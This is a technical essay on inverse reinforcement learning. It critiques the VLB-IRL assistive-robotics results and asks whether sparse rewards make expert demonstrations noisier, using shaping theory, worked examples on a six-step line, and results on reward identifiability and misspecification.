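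A learner can outperform a noisy expert without any special protection against noise. VLB-IRL's learner on the four robots was a TD3 policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. If the PPO expert's actions were scattered around a good choice, a learner that settled on the middle of them would avoid some of the expert's errors. Gui and Doshi suspected that the other methods fell short because of the objectives they optimise, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

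### Results on the assistive tasks

On the assistive tasks, the gaps between the methods were much larger. To compare the tasks, we can rescale each learner's average return so that the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{learner}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}{\bar R_{\text{expert}} - \bar R_{\text{random}}}$$

| Method | Feeding | Bed bathing | Itch scratching |
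|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| f-IRL | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GAIL | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| VLB-IRL | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

(The method f-IRL looks for a reward under which the learner visits states as often as the expert does.)

VLB-IRL came closest to the expert on all three tasks and was far ahead of the other methods on feeding. On bed bathing, it got only about a third of the way from random behaviour to the expert. Yet Gui and Doshi wrote that VLB-IRL was the only method that could "successfully achieve the goal". They gave no success rates, so they presumably based this on the average returns, which were positive for VLB-IRL on every task and negative for all the other methods.

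A robot with a negative average can still succeed regularly. GAIL averaged −51 on feeding. A robot that performed like the expert in a quarter of episodes and like the random policy in the rest would average −50, with a standard deviation of about 98. GAIL's standard deviation was 76, which is lower but still far above the random policy's 9, so some of its episodes or training runs probably went much better than others.

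A positive average doesn't prove success either, because the bathing robot earns reward for wiping even when it cleans too little of the arm to pass the simulator's threshold. VLB-IRL averaged 11 on this task, which could mean a few good washes among many poor ones or a small amount of wiping in almost every episode.

### How often comparable experts succeed

The simulator's designers did report success rates. Erickson and colleagues used PPO to train a separate policy for each of four robots on each task, for 10 million time steps. They trained each policy three times with different random seeds, kept the best of the three and tested it on 100 episodes with a person who held still. For each task, they gave the success rate of the robot with the highest average reward:

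| Task | Best robot | Its average return | Success rate | Sawyer's average return | Gui and Doshi's Sawyer expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Baxter | 109 | 88% | 96 | 118 |
| Bed bathing | Sawyer | 109 | 24% | 109 | 68 |
| Itch scratching | Jaco | 281 | 54% | 137 | 62 |

Bed bathing allows the most direct comparison, because the best robot on that task was the Sawyer arm, which Gui and Doshi also used. Its policy averaged a return of 109 and failed in 76% of episodes, while Gui and Doshi's expert averaged 68. If their version of the simulator calculates rewards the same way, their expert was probably no more successful, and most of the 50 demonstrations showed a robot failing to wash the person's arm properly.

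The scratching expert also looks weak. It earned less than half of what the designers' Sawyer policy earned, and even the much better Jaco policy succeeded only about half the time. On feeding, Gui and Doshi's expert earned more than any of the designers' four robots, so it probably succeeded often. The expert's spread was also smallest on this task, and VLB-IRL came closest to the expert here.

These comparisons are rough because the two teams used different training algorithms and possibly different versions of the reward, and because a policy with a higher return doesn't always succeed more often. Still, they suggest that the spread on bathing and scratching comes from experts that partly fail at the task rather than from unsteady movements by skilled experts. A learner that perfectly copied an expert that partly fails would fail just as often.

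In their second experiment, Erickson and colleagues kept the same reward function but let the person move as well, and trained person and robot together on a shared reward. The best success rate rose from 24% to 81% on bathing, from 54% to 68% on scratching and from 88% to 99% on feeding. The two bathing rates come from different robots, Sawyer and then Jaco, but Sawyer's return also rose, from 109 to 166. Much of the experts' difficulty therefore seems to be physical, since a person who can turn an arm exposes places that the robot otherwise struggles to reach.

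### What the comparison cannot separate

Even if the assistive experts were noisier, the experiments wouldn't show that the goal-based reward was the reason. The assistive tasks also use a different kind of robot from the locomotion tasks, involve physical contact with a person and have more varied starting conditions.

The training algorithm also changed, from TD3 to SAC, and the choice of algorithm can have a large effect. In Gui and Doshi's own results on HalfCheetah, the expert's spread rose from 1.5% to 12% of its gap to the random policy when PPO replaced TD3 with the same dense reward. That is nearly as high as the 14% on feeding.

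The experts also differed in how carefully they were trained. The agents in the public collection have settings chosen for each task, while the SAC experts used mostly default settings. Gui and Doshi also specified random noise with a scale of 0.2 on the SAC experts' actions, which normally helps an agent explore during training. If they left it on while recording the 50 episodes, it would have added errors unrelated to the goal.

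The scale of the reward is another possible cause. The gap between the random policy and the expert is about 10,000 on HalfCheetah and 89 on bed bathing. Dividing by the gap makes the spreads comparable, but it can't undo any effect the scale had on the expert's behaviour. SAC balances the reward against the bonus for unpredictability, so if the bonus has a fixed weight, smaller rewards make the policy more random. Common implementations adjust the weight automatically, which should reduce this effect.

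Gui and Doshi acknowledged that training is often unstable in adversarial methods, among which they included VLB-IRL. When training is unstable, a learner's score depends heavily on which saved version of its policy the experimenter evaluates. Picking the version with the highest true return uses a reward that the learner isn't supposed to know, and it can most benefit a method whose performance swings widely. Most of the other methods also ran with the same learner settings as VLB-IRL, which may have suited them less well.

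### What happened next

The VLB-IRL paper appears to have remained a preprint, and there is no sign that an independent group has repeated its assistive experiments. The closest thing to a follow-up is a preprint by the same authors, *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025), last revised in December 2025. It presents a method that learns a reward from two versions of a task and uses it to train a policy on a third. Its experiments include feeding and scratching with the Sawyer arm, but it doesn't compare against VLB-IRL, so it doesn't test the earlier result.

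The new preprint describes a reward for feeding that is sparse and terminal. The robot gets −1 if it spills the food, +10 if it feeds the person, and nothing otherwise. But the reported returns don't fit this description, which would keep them between −1 and 10. In two versions of the feeding task, the experts averaged 11.3 and 12.8, and behaviour cloning averaged −75 and −81. The returns must therefore include something else, perhaps the simulator's usual step-by-step terms.

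The scale has also changed, since the feeding expert averaged 118 in the earlier preprint, so one can't combine the two sets of results. In the new experiments, the scratching expert's average return was −1.2, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so it would not count as achieving the goal if that required a positive average return.

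## Does paying only for completion make experts noisier?

Gui and Doshi gave no argument for their claim that goal-based tasks produce noisier experts. A plausible one would need four premises:

- A reward that arrives only on completion does not penalise wasted steps.
- An expert that follows such a reward will therefore waste steps.
- Agents struggle to learn from such a reward, so an expert trained on it often ends up half-trained.
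- A dense reward avoids both problems.

Counting paths on the line is enough to test the premises about wasted steps. Whether experts end up half-trained is a question for experiments.

### Wasted steps on the line

Of the 64 possible action sequences on the line, 8 reach the goal. Four go straight there and differ only in the two choices that have no effect, and the other four each contain one detour.

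Suppose the expert earns 5 on arrival and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Every successful sequence has a return of 5 and every failed one a return of 0, so the maximum-entropy expert succeeds with probability

$$\frac{8e^5}{8e^5 + 56} \approx 0.955$$

All eight successful sequences are equally likely, so half of the expert's successes contain a detour. A larger reward for arrival makes the expert succeed more often but doesn't change this proportion. The expert succeeds in 28% of episodes when the reward is 1 and in 99.97% when it is 10.

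The reward discourages detours only if it is higher for arriving early than for arriving late. The step cost does this by subtracting 3 from the return for going straight and 5 for a detour. Each direct sequence is therefore $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as each detour, and detours fall to about 12% of successes.

So an undiscounted arrival reward doesn't penalize wasted steps. Discounting does penalize them, even when the reward comes only on completion. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses a discounted reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and points out that a state's value then reflects how many steps the agent will need to reach the goal. On the line, with a reward of 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a third of the maximum-entropy expert's successes contain a detour, compared with half without discounting.

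An expert doesn't have to waste steps just because they carry no penalty. Under the undiscounted arrival reward, an optimal expert could always choose right when both actions are equally good, and never make a detour. Another optimal expert might toss a coin whenever either action still lets it arrive in time. It would go straight only if the coin came up "right" four times in a row, so 15 out of 16 episodes (94%) would contain a detour. Both experts always succeed and are optimal for the same reward, but they break ties differently.

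These detours don't lower the return, so they also can't explain a large spread in returns. Both optimal experts get the same return in every episode, so the standard deviation is zero whether or not they take detours.

The next table shows what happens when the expert receives a second reward in addition to the reward of 5 for arrival. All figures are for the undiscounted maximum-entropy expert.

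| Added to the arrival payment | Success rate | Successes that contain a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.5% | 50% |
| Progress reward | 99.8% | 50% |
| Step cost | 99.6% | 12% |
| Distance reward | Over 99.9% | 1.4% |

The progress reward and the distance reward are both dense, but the progress reward doesn't make detours rarer, while the distance reward removes nearly all of them. The step cost is sparse and removes most of them. A dense reward can therefore produce a cleaner expert, but its density isn't the reason.

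### Shaping does not change the action gaps

The progress reward fails to discourage detours because it is an example of potential-based shaping, and this general reason is the main objection to the argument. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward on each step, where $\Phi(s)$ is a function of the state called the potential. On the line, with no discounting, the potential is minus the distance to the goal.

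As Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) recount in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof also covers experts that make mistakes. Write $Q$ for the action values under the original reward and $Q'$ for those under the shaped one. For any policy,

$$Q'(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)\right] = Q(s_0,a_0) - \Phi(s_0)$$

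$$\text{so} \quad Q'(s,a) - Q'(s,b) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \quad \text{for any two actions } a \text{ and } b.$$

The first line holds because the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, as long as the potential at the end of the episode is zero or discounting makes it negligible. Shaping therefore shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, so the action gaps stay the same.

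Suppose an expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Shaping multiplies this term by the same factor, $\exp(-\beta\Phi(s))$, for every action in state $s$, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The expert therefore makes each mistake equally often under the sparse reward and its dense, shaped version.

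In cell 0 with six steps left, for example, left and right both have an optimal value of 5 under the arrival payment. Adding the progress reward raises both to 9, so the expert still has no reason to prefer right.

The condition about the end of the episode explains why the progress reward raised the success rate from 95.5% to 99.8%. An agent that runs out of time before it reaches the goal has collected less progress reward than one that arrives. If the designer adds a final reward equal to the remaining distance, which is the same as setting the final potential to zero, every sequence gains exactly 4 in extra reward and the success rate goes back to 95.5%.

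The distance reward and the step penalty are not shaping terms of this kind, so they change the action gaps. For the first step on the line, the gap is 0 with the arrival reward alone, 2 with the step penalty added, and 9 with the distance reward added instead. Predictions of how cleanly an expert will behave should be based on these gaps, which can't be inferred from whether a reward is sparse or dense.

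The proof, however, applies only to an expert that has learned its action values correctly, and doesn't cover how long that learning takes. Memarian and colleagues note that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial value estimates, whose effect further training can erase. Good initial estimates could still save a lot of training, so shaping might keep an expert from being left half-trained, even though it can't make a fully trained one less noisy.

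### Small rewards and frequent mistakes

The size of the reward affects the action gaps directly. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 50 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that steps the wrong way has to undo the step, so it arrives after 52 steps instead of 50. The wrong step costs

$$0.99^{49} - 0.99^{51} \approx 0.611 - 0.599 = 0.012$$

An expert that chooses between two actions in proportion to $\exp(10\,Q^*)$ picks the right one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.12}) \approx 53\%$. At that rate, it gets about six cells closer to the goal per hundred steps. Even one step from the goal, the two actions' $Q^*$ values differ by only 0.02, so the expert picks the right one just 55% of the time.

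Multiplying the reward by 100 raises the gap to 1.2, and the expert then makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000 choices. The goal is the same and the reward is just as sparse, but the expert, which had wandered almost at random, now walks nearly straight to the goal.

A step cost has the same effect as this larger reward. If the agent pays 1 for every step until it arrives on step $n$, and nothing afterwards, its discounted return is

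$$-\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\gamma^t = -\frac{1-\gamma^{n-1}}{1-\gamma} = 100\left(\gamma^{n-1} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and no time limit, a goal worth 1 that is reached on step $n$ gives a return of $\gamma^{n-1}$. A penalty of 1 for each step before step $n$ gives a return of $100\gamma^{n-1} - 100$. The constant has no effect on the agent's choices, so the penalty is equivalent to making the goal worth 100. Discounting the goal reward therefore already penalises delay, though perhaps too weakly to affect a noisy expert's behaviour.

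Memarian and colleagues proved that, when transitions are deterministic, two rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies. But the order doesn't determine the behavior of an expert that makes mistakes, because how often it makes them depends on how far apart the values are.

Gui and Doshi trained their assistive experts with SAC, which adds a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by $\alpha$. The ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ includes the bonus. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to the factor of 10 in the example. If the weight is fixed, smaller rewards therefore make even a perfectly trained policy more random.

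Implementations that adjust $\alpha$ automatically, such as the one Memarian and colleagues used, raise it when the policy is less random than a target level and lower it when the policy is more random. Multiplying all rewards by 100 can therefore increase $\alpha$ by the same factor and leave the policy unchanged. The policy's overall randomness then depends on the target, which the experimenter sets. The experimenter can also remove this randomness from the demonstrations by recording the policy's average action in each state instead of a random draw.

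### Training on sparse and dense versions of the same task

An agent that learns by trial and error has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything from an arrival reward. On the line, a random policy succeeds in one episode out of eight. If the goal were five times as far away (20 cells) and the episode five times as long (30 steps), the chance would be about 1 in 5,200.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this matters and presents a way around it. A simulated Fetch arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. With the sparse reward, DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only a little, and only on sliding.

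Their remedy, HER, reuses failed episodes. If the robot pushes the box to the wrong place, HER stores the episode a second time with that place as the target, which turns it into a success. DDPG with HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with dense ones based on the object's distance from the target. With these rewards, DDPG failed on all the tasks, with or without HER. They suggested that this was because maximising the dense reward is not the same as having the object near the target at the end, and because the dense reward penalises the robot for moving the box the wrong way, which discourages it from experimenting. In some runs, the robot learned not to touch the box.

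A year later, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of reward more systematically in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DDPG with and without HER on slightly revised Fetch tasks and on tasks in which a simulated 24-joint Shadow Hand had to turn a block, an egg or a pen. They ran each combination five times and reported median success rates as learning curves.

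With HER, the robot could learn from both rewards this time, but it succeeded more often with the sparse one. Without HER, the dense reward was usually easier to learn from, but on the hand tasks DDPG often failed to learn at all. Plappert and colleagues suspected that dense rewards push the robot towards one strategy. For instance, getting a good grip before turning an object may help, but a dense reward encourages the robot to turn it immediately.

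The strongest evidence that sparse rewards hinder training comes from experiments with the Adroit hand. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) measured how many hours of simulated practice the hand needed to succeed in 90% of its attempts. The table gives their results. "Shaped" here means a dense reward designed manually for the task, which is not necessarily potential-based.

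| Task | Shaped reward | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 98 | Never | 5.8 |
| Hammer in a nail | 50 | Never | 6.1 |
| Open a door | 16 | Never | 4.7 |
| Turn a pen | 96 | 322 | 3.3 |

On three of the four tasks, the agent never succeeded through random exploration, so it learned nothing from the sparse reward. Such an agent is much worse than a half-trained expert, but it doesn't lead to noisy demonstrations, because nobody would record it as an expert.

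The agents trained on the shaped reward reached 90% success, but Rajeswaran and colleagues described their behaviour as noisy, erratic and unnatural. For example, the hand held the hammer oddly and used its wrist in a strange way to unlatch the door. An agent that had learned to move one ball also performed badly when the ball's size or weight changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't easily measure the quality of the movements, but their observations still count against the premise that a dense reward makes an expert clean.

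Dense rewards can also leave an agent able to do only part of a task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a robot had to stack one brick on another. It failed when rewarded only for the finished stack. Adding a reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly. When the reward also depended on the distance to the first brick, the robot learned to grasp much faster but still didn't learn to stack. Demonstrations from that robot would repeatedly show a competent grasp followed by a failure to stack.

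All of these tasks have a goal, so they don't show what a delay would do on its own. Memarian and colleagues tested that on six locomotion tasks, including Hopper and Ant. They withheld the usual rewards and gave the agent the total every 20 steps. SAC learned more slowly from these delayed rewards than from a dense reward that their method inferred by ranking the agent's own trajectories. On five of the six tasks, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original dense reward, or better. A locomotion expert could therefore end up only partly trained if its rewards came late and training stopped early.

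### How directly the trained agents move

Success rates and training times don't reveal whether an agent takes a direct route once it has learned the task. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC agents on an easy and a hard version of Reacher, the arm-reaching task, and used three rewards:

- The dense reward was minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it.
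- The contact reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The step cost was 1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped.

They trained 30 agents for each combination of reward and version, and tested every agent on 500 episodes. Agents learned fastest from the dense reward and slowest from the step cost, which also gave the most erratic learning curves. Once trained, however, the step-cost agents reached the target fastest, by a factor of about three on the easy version and two on the hard one, and stayed inside it longer. On the hard version, they also earned more of the dense reward than the agents trained on that reward.

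This is the opposite of what the argument for noisy experts implies, since the agents with the dense reward took the longer routes. The contact reward is 1 higher than the step cost on every step, inside and outside the target. In episodes of equal length, a constant difference wouldn't change which behaviour is best, so the advantage of the step cost probably comes from other changes that Vasan and colleagues made along with it. Episodes with the step cost ended on arrival, whereas the others ran for 1,000 steps, and only the step-cost agents had to bring the arm almost to rest.

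Vasan and colleagues also found that they could predict whether an agent would learn at all from the per-step penalty by counting how often it reached the goal by chance before training. They judged that ten arrivals in 20,000 steps are enough. The six-step line easily meets that standard, with more than 400 arrivals, but the version with the goal 20 cells away falls far short, with one arrival in about 156,000 steps. They used this rule to choose time limits for four real robots, which learned to reach their targets from camera images within two to three hours.

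None of these teams compared demonstrations from agents trained with sparse rewards to those from agents trained with dense rewards on the same task. Vasan and colleagues came closest, but they measured only arrival times and time spent at the target, on a simple arm. Whether actions vary more under one reward than the other remains untested.

The expert may not have been trained on the benchmark's reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues needed demonstrations for the sparse pen task, so they trained an agent on a shaped reward for a long time and recorded its behavior. Zhu and colleagues studied sparse rewards together with poor demonstrations, but treated them as separate conditions. They assumed only that the demonstrator gets more reward than a random policy does, and didn't derive its mistakes from the sparse reward.

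Newer studies still combine sparse rewards with demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses eight sparse-reward tasks for the Fetch arm and the Shadow Hand. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) trains on 10 demonstrations for Adroit's hammer, pen and door tasks. For such studies, how the expert learned the task matters more than whether the environment is labelled as sparse-reward.

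### Human experts

The argument doesn't apply to people, because a person who steers a robot doesn't receive the simulator's reward. Replacing a sparse reward with a dense one wouldn't change how the person moves unless the experimenter displayed the score. People also already know the goal, so they don't need to discover it by chance. Their noise must have other causes, such as effort, habit and the controls.

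Effort acts like a private reward function. If a person disliked each step on the line as much as a step penalty of 1, a maximum-entropy model of that person would predict detours in 12% of successes, even if the official reward came only on arrival. Effort can also make demonstrations worse, as when a tired person stops correcting small errors. A habit, such as going back to check a door, adds steps that serve no purpose in the task, whatever the official reward.

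The controls can prevent even a skilled person from moving well. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, studied people who operate a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick can move the arm in only some directions at a time, so the person has to switch modes, which makes the movement slow and segmented, though it still heads for the goal. A real robot that imitated such demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it in place. It took 12 seconds when it instead learned from the same people how close each state was to the goal and was free to choose its own movements.

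The interface for the Adroit tasks had a different weakness. People wore a motion-tracking glove and a virtual-reality headset, which gave them no sense of touch. This made turning a pen so difficult that Rajeswaran and colleagues used demonstrations from a trained agent for that task instead. They also deliberately added a little random noise to the hand's motors on every step so that the data would include states slightly off the ideal path.

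Despite these imperfections, agents that learned from the demonstrations and the sparse reward moved the hand more like a person would than agents trained on the shaped reward, and they coped better when the ball's size or weight changed. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), people held a Sawyer arm at the wrist and guided it through the task instead of using remote controls. A few of these demonstrations, combined with a sparse reward, were a practical alternative to designing a dense reward.

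## What a goal-reaching demonstration reveals about the reward

Suppose an expert on the line steps right four times and then waits in cell 4. An observer who assumes the expert is optimal could explain this with a reward of 5 on arrival, a penalty of 1 for each step outside the goal, or a reward of 1 for each cell of progress. Going straight to the goal is optimal under all three. A thousand more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help the observer choose between these rewards, because each fits all three equally well.

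*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that such ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. In the original six-step task, an optimal agent reaches cell 4 under any of the three rewards. But if the episode lasts only three steps, the agent can't reach the goal. The progress reward still sends it to cell 3, while the arrival reward and the step cost give it no reason to prefer either direction.

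### What unlimited data leave open

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every reward that makes a given expert optimal in a task with a fixed number of steps. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, it amounts to

$$r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - V_{t+1}(s') - A_t(s,a)$$

Here $V_t(s)$ can be any number for each state and time step, except that it is zero after the last step. The penalty $A_t(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for other actions.

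An expert that makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one, because how often it makes each mistake depends on how much reward it loses. Jeon, Su and colleagues explain in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a constant reward is consistent with any optimal expert, but not with every expert that also receives a bonus for unpredictability, because the bonus makes the best policy unique. On the line, a maximum-entropy expert with a constant reward would choose left and right equally often and reach the goal in one episode out of eight. If such an expert nearly always reaches the goal, its reward can't be constant.

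Much remains open even so. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer who knows such an expert's policy perfectly can pick any function $v(s)$ and find a reward that fits. For certain outcomes, that reward is

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability. Counting the unknowns shows why. Each cell on the line has two rewards to infer, one for left and one for right, but the policy supplies only one number per cell, since the probability of right follows from that of left. One number per cell stays free, however many demonstrations the observer collects. The free part of the formula is potential-based shaping, with $-v$ as the potential.

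Skalse and colleagues found a further ambiguity when outcomes are random and the reward can depend on them. If a robot gets a spoonful into the person's mouth half the time and spills it otherwise, a reward of 10 for delivery and 0 for a spill has the same average as a reward of 5 for both, so the two predict the same behaviour. If someone then gives the robot a better spoon that spills less often, the average rises under the first reward but stays at 5 under the second. Their theorem shows that wherever the transition probabilities change, the demonstrations may place essentially no constraint on the average reward the agent then receives.

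States that the expert never visits also leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose that all demonstrations on the line go straight to the goal, and that a learned reward gives 5 for arrival and 1.5 for each entry into cell −2. In six steps an agent can enter cell −2 at most three times, for a return of 4.5, and then has no time to reach the goal, so going straight to the goal is still optimal. If the episode lasts 20 steps, however, the best plan is to step in and out of cell −2 until step 14 and then head for the goal.

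### Data that narrow the possibilities

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can identify a reward up to a constant by watching experts pursue it under two discount factors or under sufficiently different transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the experts receive the bonus for unpredictability and that the observer knows its weight.

On the line, demonstrations under a second discount factor distinguish the arrival reward from the progress reward. Without discounting, both rewards make all eight successful action sequences equally likely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the arrival reward still makes the four detours equally likely, because they all arrive on the sixth step. But under the progress reward, a detour from cell 3 is about 1.7 times as likely as one from cell 0, because a later detour delays less of the progress. An experimenter could simulate a lower discount factor by ending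 the episode at random with a fixed probability after each step.

The two settings have to differ enough, though, because Cao and colleagues recover the reward by solving a system of linear equations. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

Demonstrations from other starting cells can also help the observer tell rewards apart. Suppose we change any reward on the line by adding 1 for each step from an even cell and subtracting 1 for each step from an odd cell, leaving the goal cell unchanged. An agent that starts in cell 0 alternates between even and odd cells until it reaches the goal, so the changes cancel in every six-step episode and no expert would behave differently. An agent that starts in cell 1 takes an odd number of steps to reach the goal, so every success returns 1 less than before, while failures return the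 same. A maximum-entropy expert starting there would therefore fail more often, which the observer could detect.

This is an instance of a general condition. Cao and colleagues showed that an observer of fixed-length episodes can identify a reward that doesn't change over time only if the agent can get from the start to every state in the same number of steps.

People's comparisons of trajectories provide different information. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons between fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that people err in a known pattern, more often when the choice is close. For example, a person who values progress would prefer the step from cell 1 to cell 2 over the reverse, while someone who cares only about arrival would be indifferent. Comparisons between whole episodes leave more of the shaping ambiguity unresolved.

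### Detours as evidence

Detours can reveal whether the expert minds taking longer. Suppose that 5 of 10 successful demonstrations contain a detour. For a maximum-entropy expert, the arrival reward predicts a detour in 50% of successes, and adding a step cost of 1 reduces this to about 12%. The likelihood ratio, which tells how many times more probable the data are under one reward than under the other, is

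$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.119^5 \times 0.881^5} \approx 77$$

The data are therefore about 77 times as likely under the reward without a step cost as under the reward with one. The number of ways to arrange five detours among ten demonstrations is the same under both rewards, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Ten direct demonstrations support the opposite conclusion. The next table compares three step costs by their likelihoods, each relative to that of the arrival reward alone.

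| Step cost added to the arrival reward | Predicted share of detours | Likelihood of 5 detours in 10 | Likelihood of no detours in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.013 | 288 |

An observer's conclusions about the step cost depend on how the observer thinks the expert chooses its actions. If the observer assumes an optimal expert, ten direct demonstrations provide no evidence about the step cost, but a single detour rules out any step cost. If the observer assumes a maximum-entropy expert, the same ten demonstrations are strong evidence for a step cost of 1.

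The table also shows that five detours in ten can't rule out a small step penalty. A penalty of 0.1 explains them almost as well as no penalty, and telling the two apart would take hundreds of demonstrations.

The ratio of 77 assumes that the researchers kept only successful demonstrations. If the ten demonstrations are all the episodes the expert attempted, the absence of failures is also evidence. With an arrival reward of 5, the probability of ten successes in a row is 63% without the step cost and 96% with it, which lowers the ratio to about 50.

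Discarding failures can even hide whether the expert wanted to reach the goal. An expert with no reward chooses actions at random, so all eight successful sequences are equally likely. They are also equally likely for an expert with the arrival reward, so an observer who sees only successes can't tell the two experts apart, no matter how many successes there are. Including failures lets the observer distinguish them, because the random expert fails far more often.

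### Is it the reward or the expert?

The calculation so far has assumed that the expert follows each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. A more general model uses $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more random behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a step penalty of 1, the model expert takes detours in 45% of its successes, the same share as with $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of 0.1. The observer might think that this expert doesn't mind extra steps, when it dislikes them but is bad at avoiding them.

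Failures help only partly, because the demonstrations determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. An expert with $\beta = 0.1$, a step cost of 1 and an arrival reward of 5 would succeed in 22% of episodes, so a high success rate rules out this combination. But if the arrival reward is 50, this expert behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$, a step cost of 0.1 and an arrival reward of 5.

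A wrong $\beta$ is fairly harmless, because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a learner with a wrong $\beta$ can still rank all policies correctly. They also proved that this is the only error in the model of the expert for which the standard noisy models guarantee a correct ranking.

If the learned reward only needs to have the right optimal policies, some models, such as the Boltzmann model, tolerate more deviation from their assumptions about the expert. The Boltzmann model assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, but it works for any expert that, in every state, takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions more often than the others. The person who always goes back from cell 1 to check a door doesn't meet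 this condition, because they leave cell 1 to the left as often as to the right. Since every episode contains a detour, a maximum-entropy learner would infer a reward for taking longer, even if the person disliked the extra steps.

Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models can't guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer gets the discount factor wrong. For example, suppose the expert on the line doesn't discount and has an arrival reward of 5, so half its successes contain a detour, but the observer assumes $\gamma = 0.9$. The observer then has to explain why the expert doesn't hurry more. A reward of 9.4 on arrival plus 0.94 for every step that ends outside the goal fits the behaviour exactly, including the failures. An agent that doesn't discount and is trained on this reward would always delay its arrival until the last possible step.

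Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would produce a nearly correct ranking of policies. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that, for a very wide class of expert models, even arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the observed policy can remove the guarantee that the learned reward is accurate. These are worst-case results, so the effect on a particular task may be slight. If the observer on the line assumes $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for each step outside the goal shrinks to 0.05. That reward would still make an undiscounted agent delay, but on the line the delay does no harm if the agent arrives in time.

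Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, pushed the problem to its limit by assuming nothing about how the expert turns its reward into behaviour. They called this process the planner. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. An expert who always steps right on the line could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

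- It wants to reach cell 4 and plans well.
- It wants nothing and steps right regardless.
- It enjoys stepping right and doesn't think ahead.
- It wants to avoid cell 4 and always picks the worst action for that purpose.

Preferring simple descriptions doesn't rule out the stranger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the expert's policy with little extra code. A short addition to the policy then gives either a planner that ignores its reward or a reward for doing whatever the expert does, so these descriptions are almost as short as the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so preferring simplicity doesn't help distinguish an expert who wants something from one who wants the opposite and chooses actions that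 work against that goal.

They also conjectured that a sensible description of a person is longer than these, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. The conjecture doesn't apply to the line, where "wants to reach cell 4 and plans well" is a short description. Even there, simplicity doesn't rule out the expert who wants to avoid cell 4, so the observer has to assume something about the planner, for instance that the expert usually chooses better actions over worse ones.

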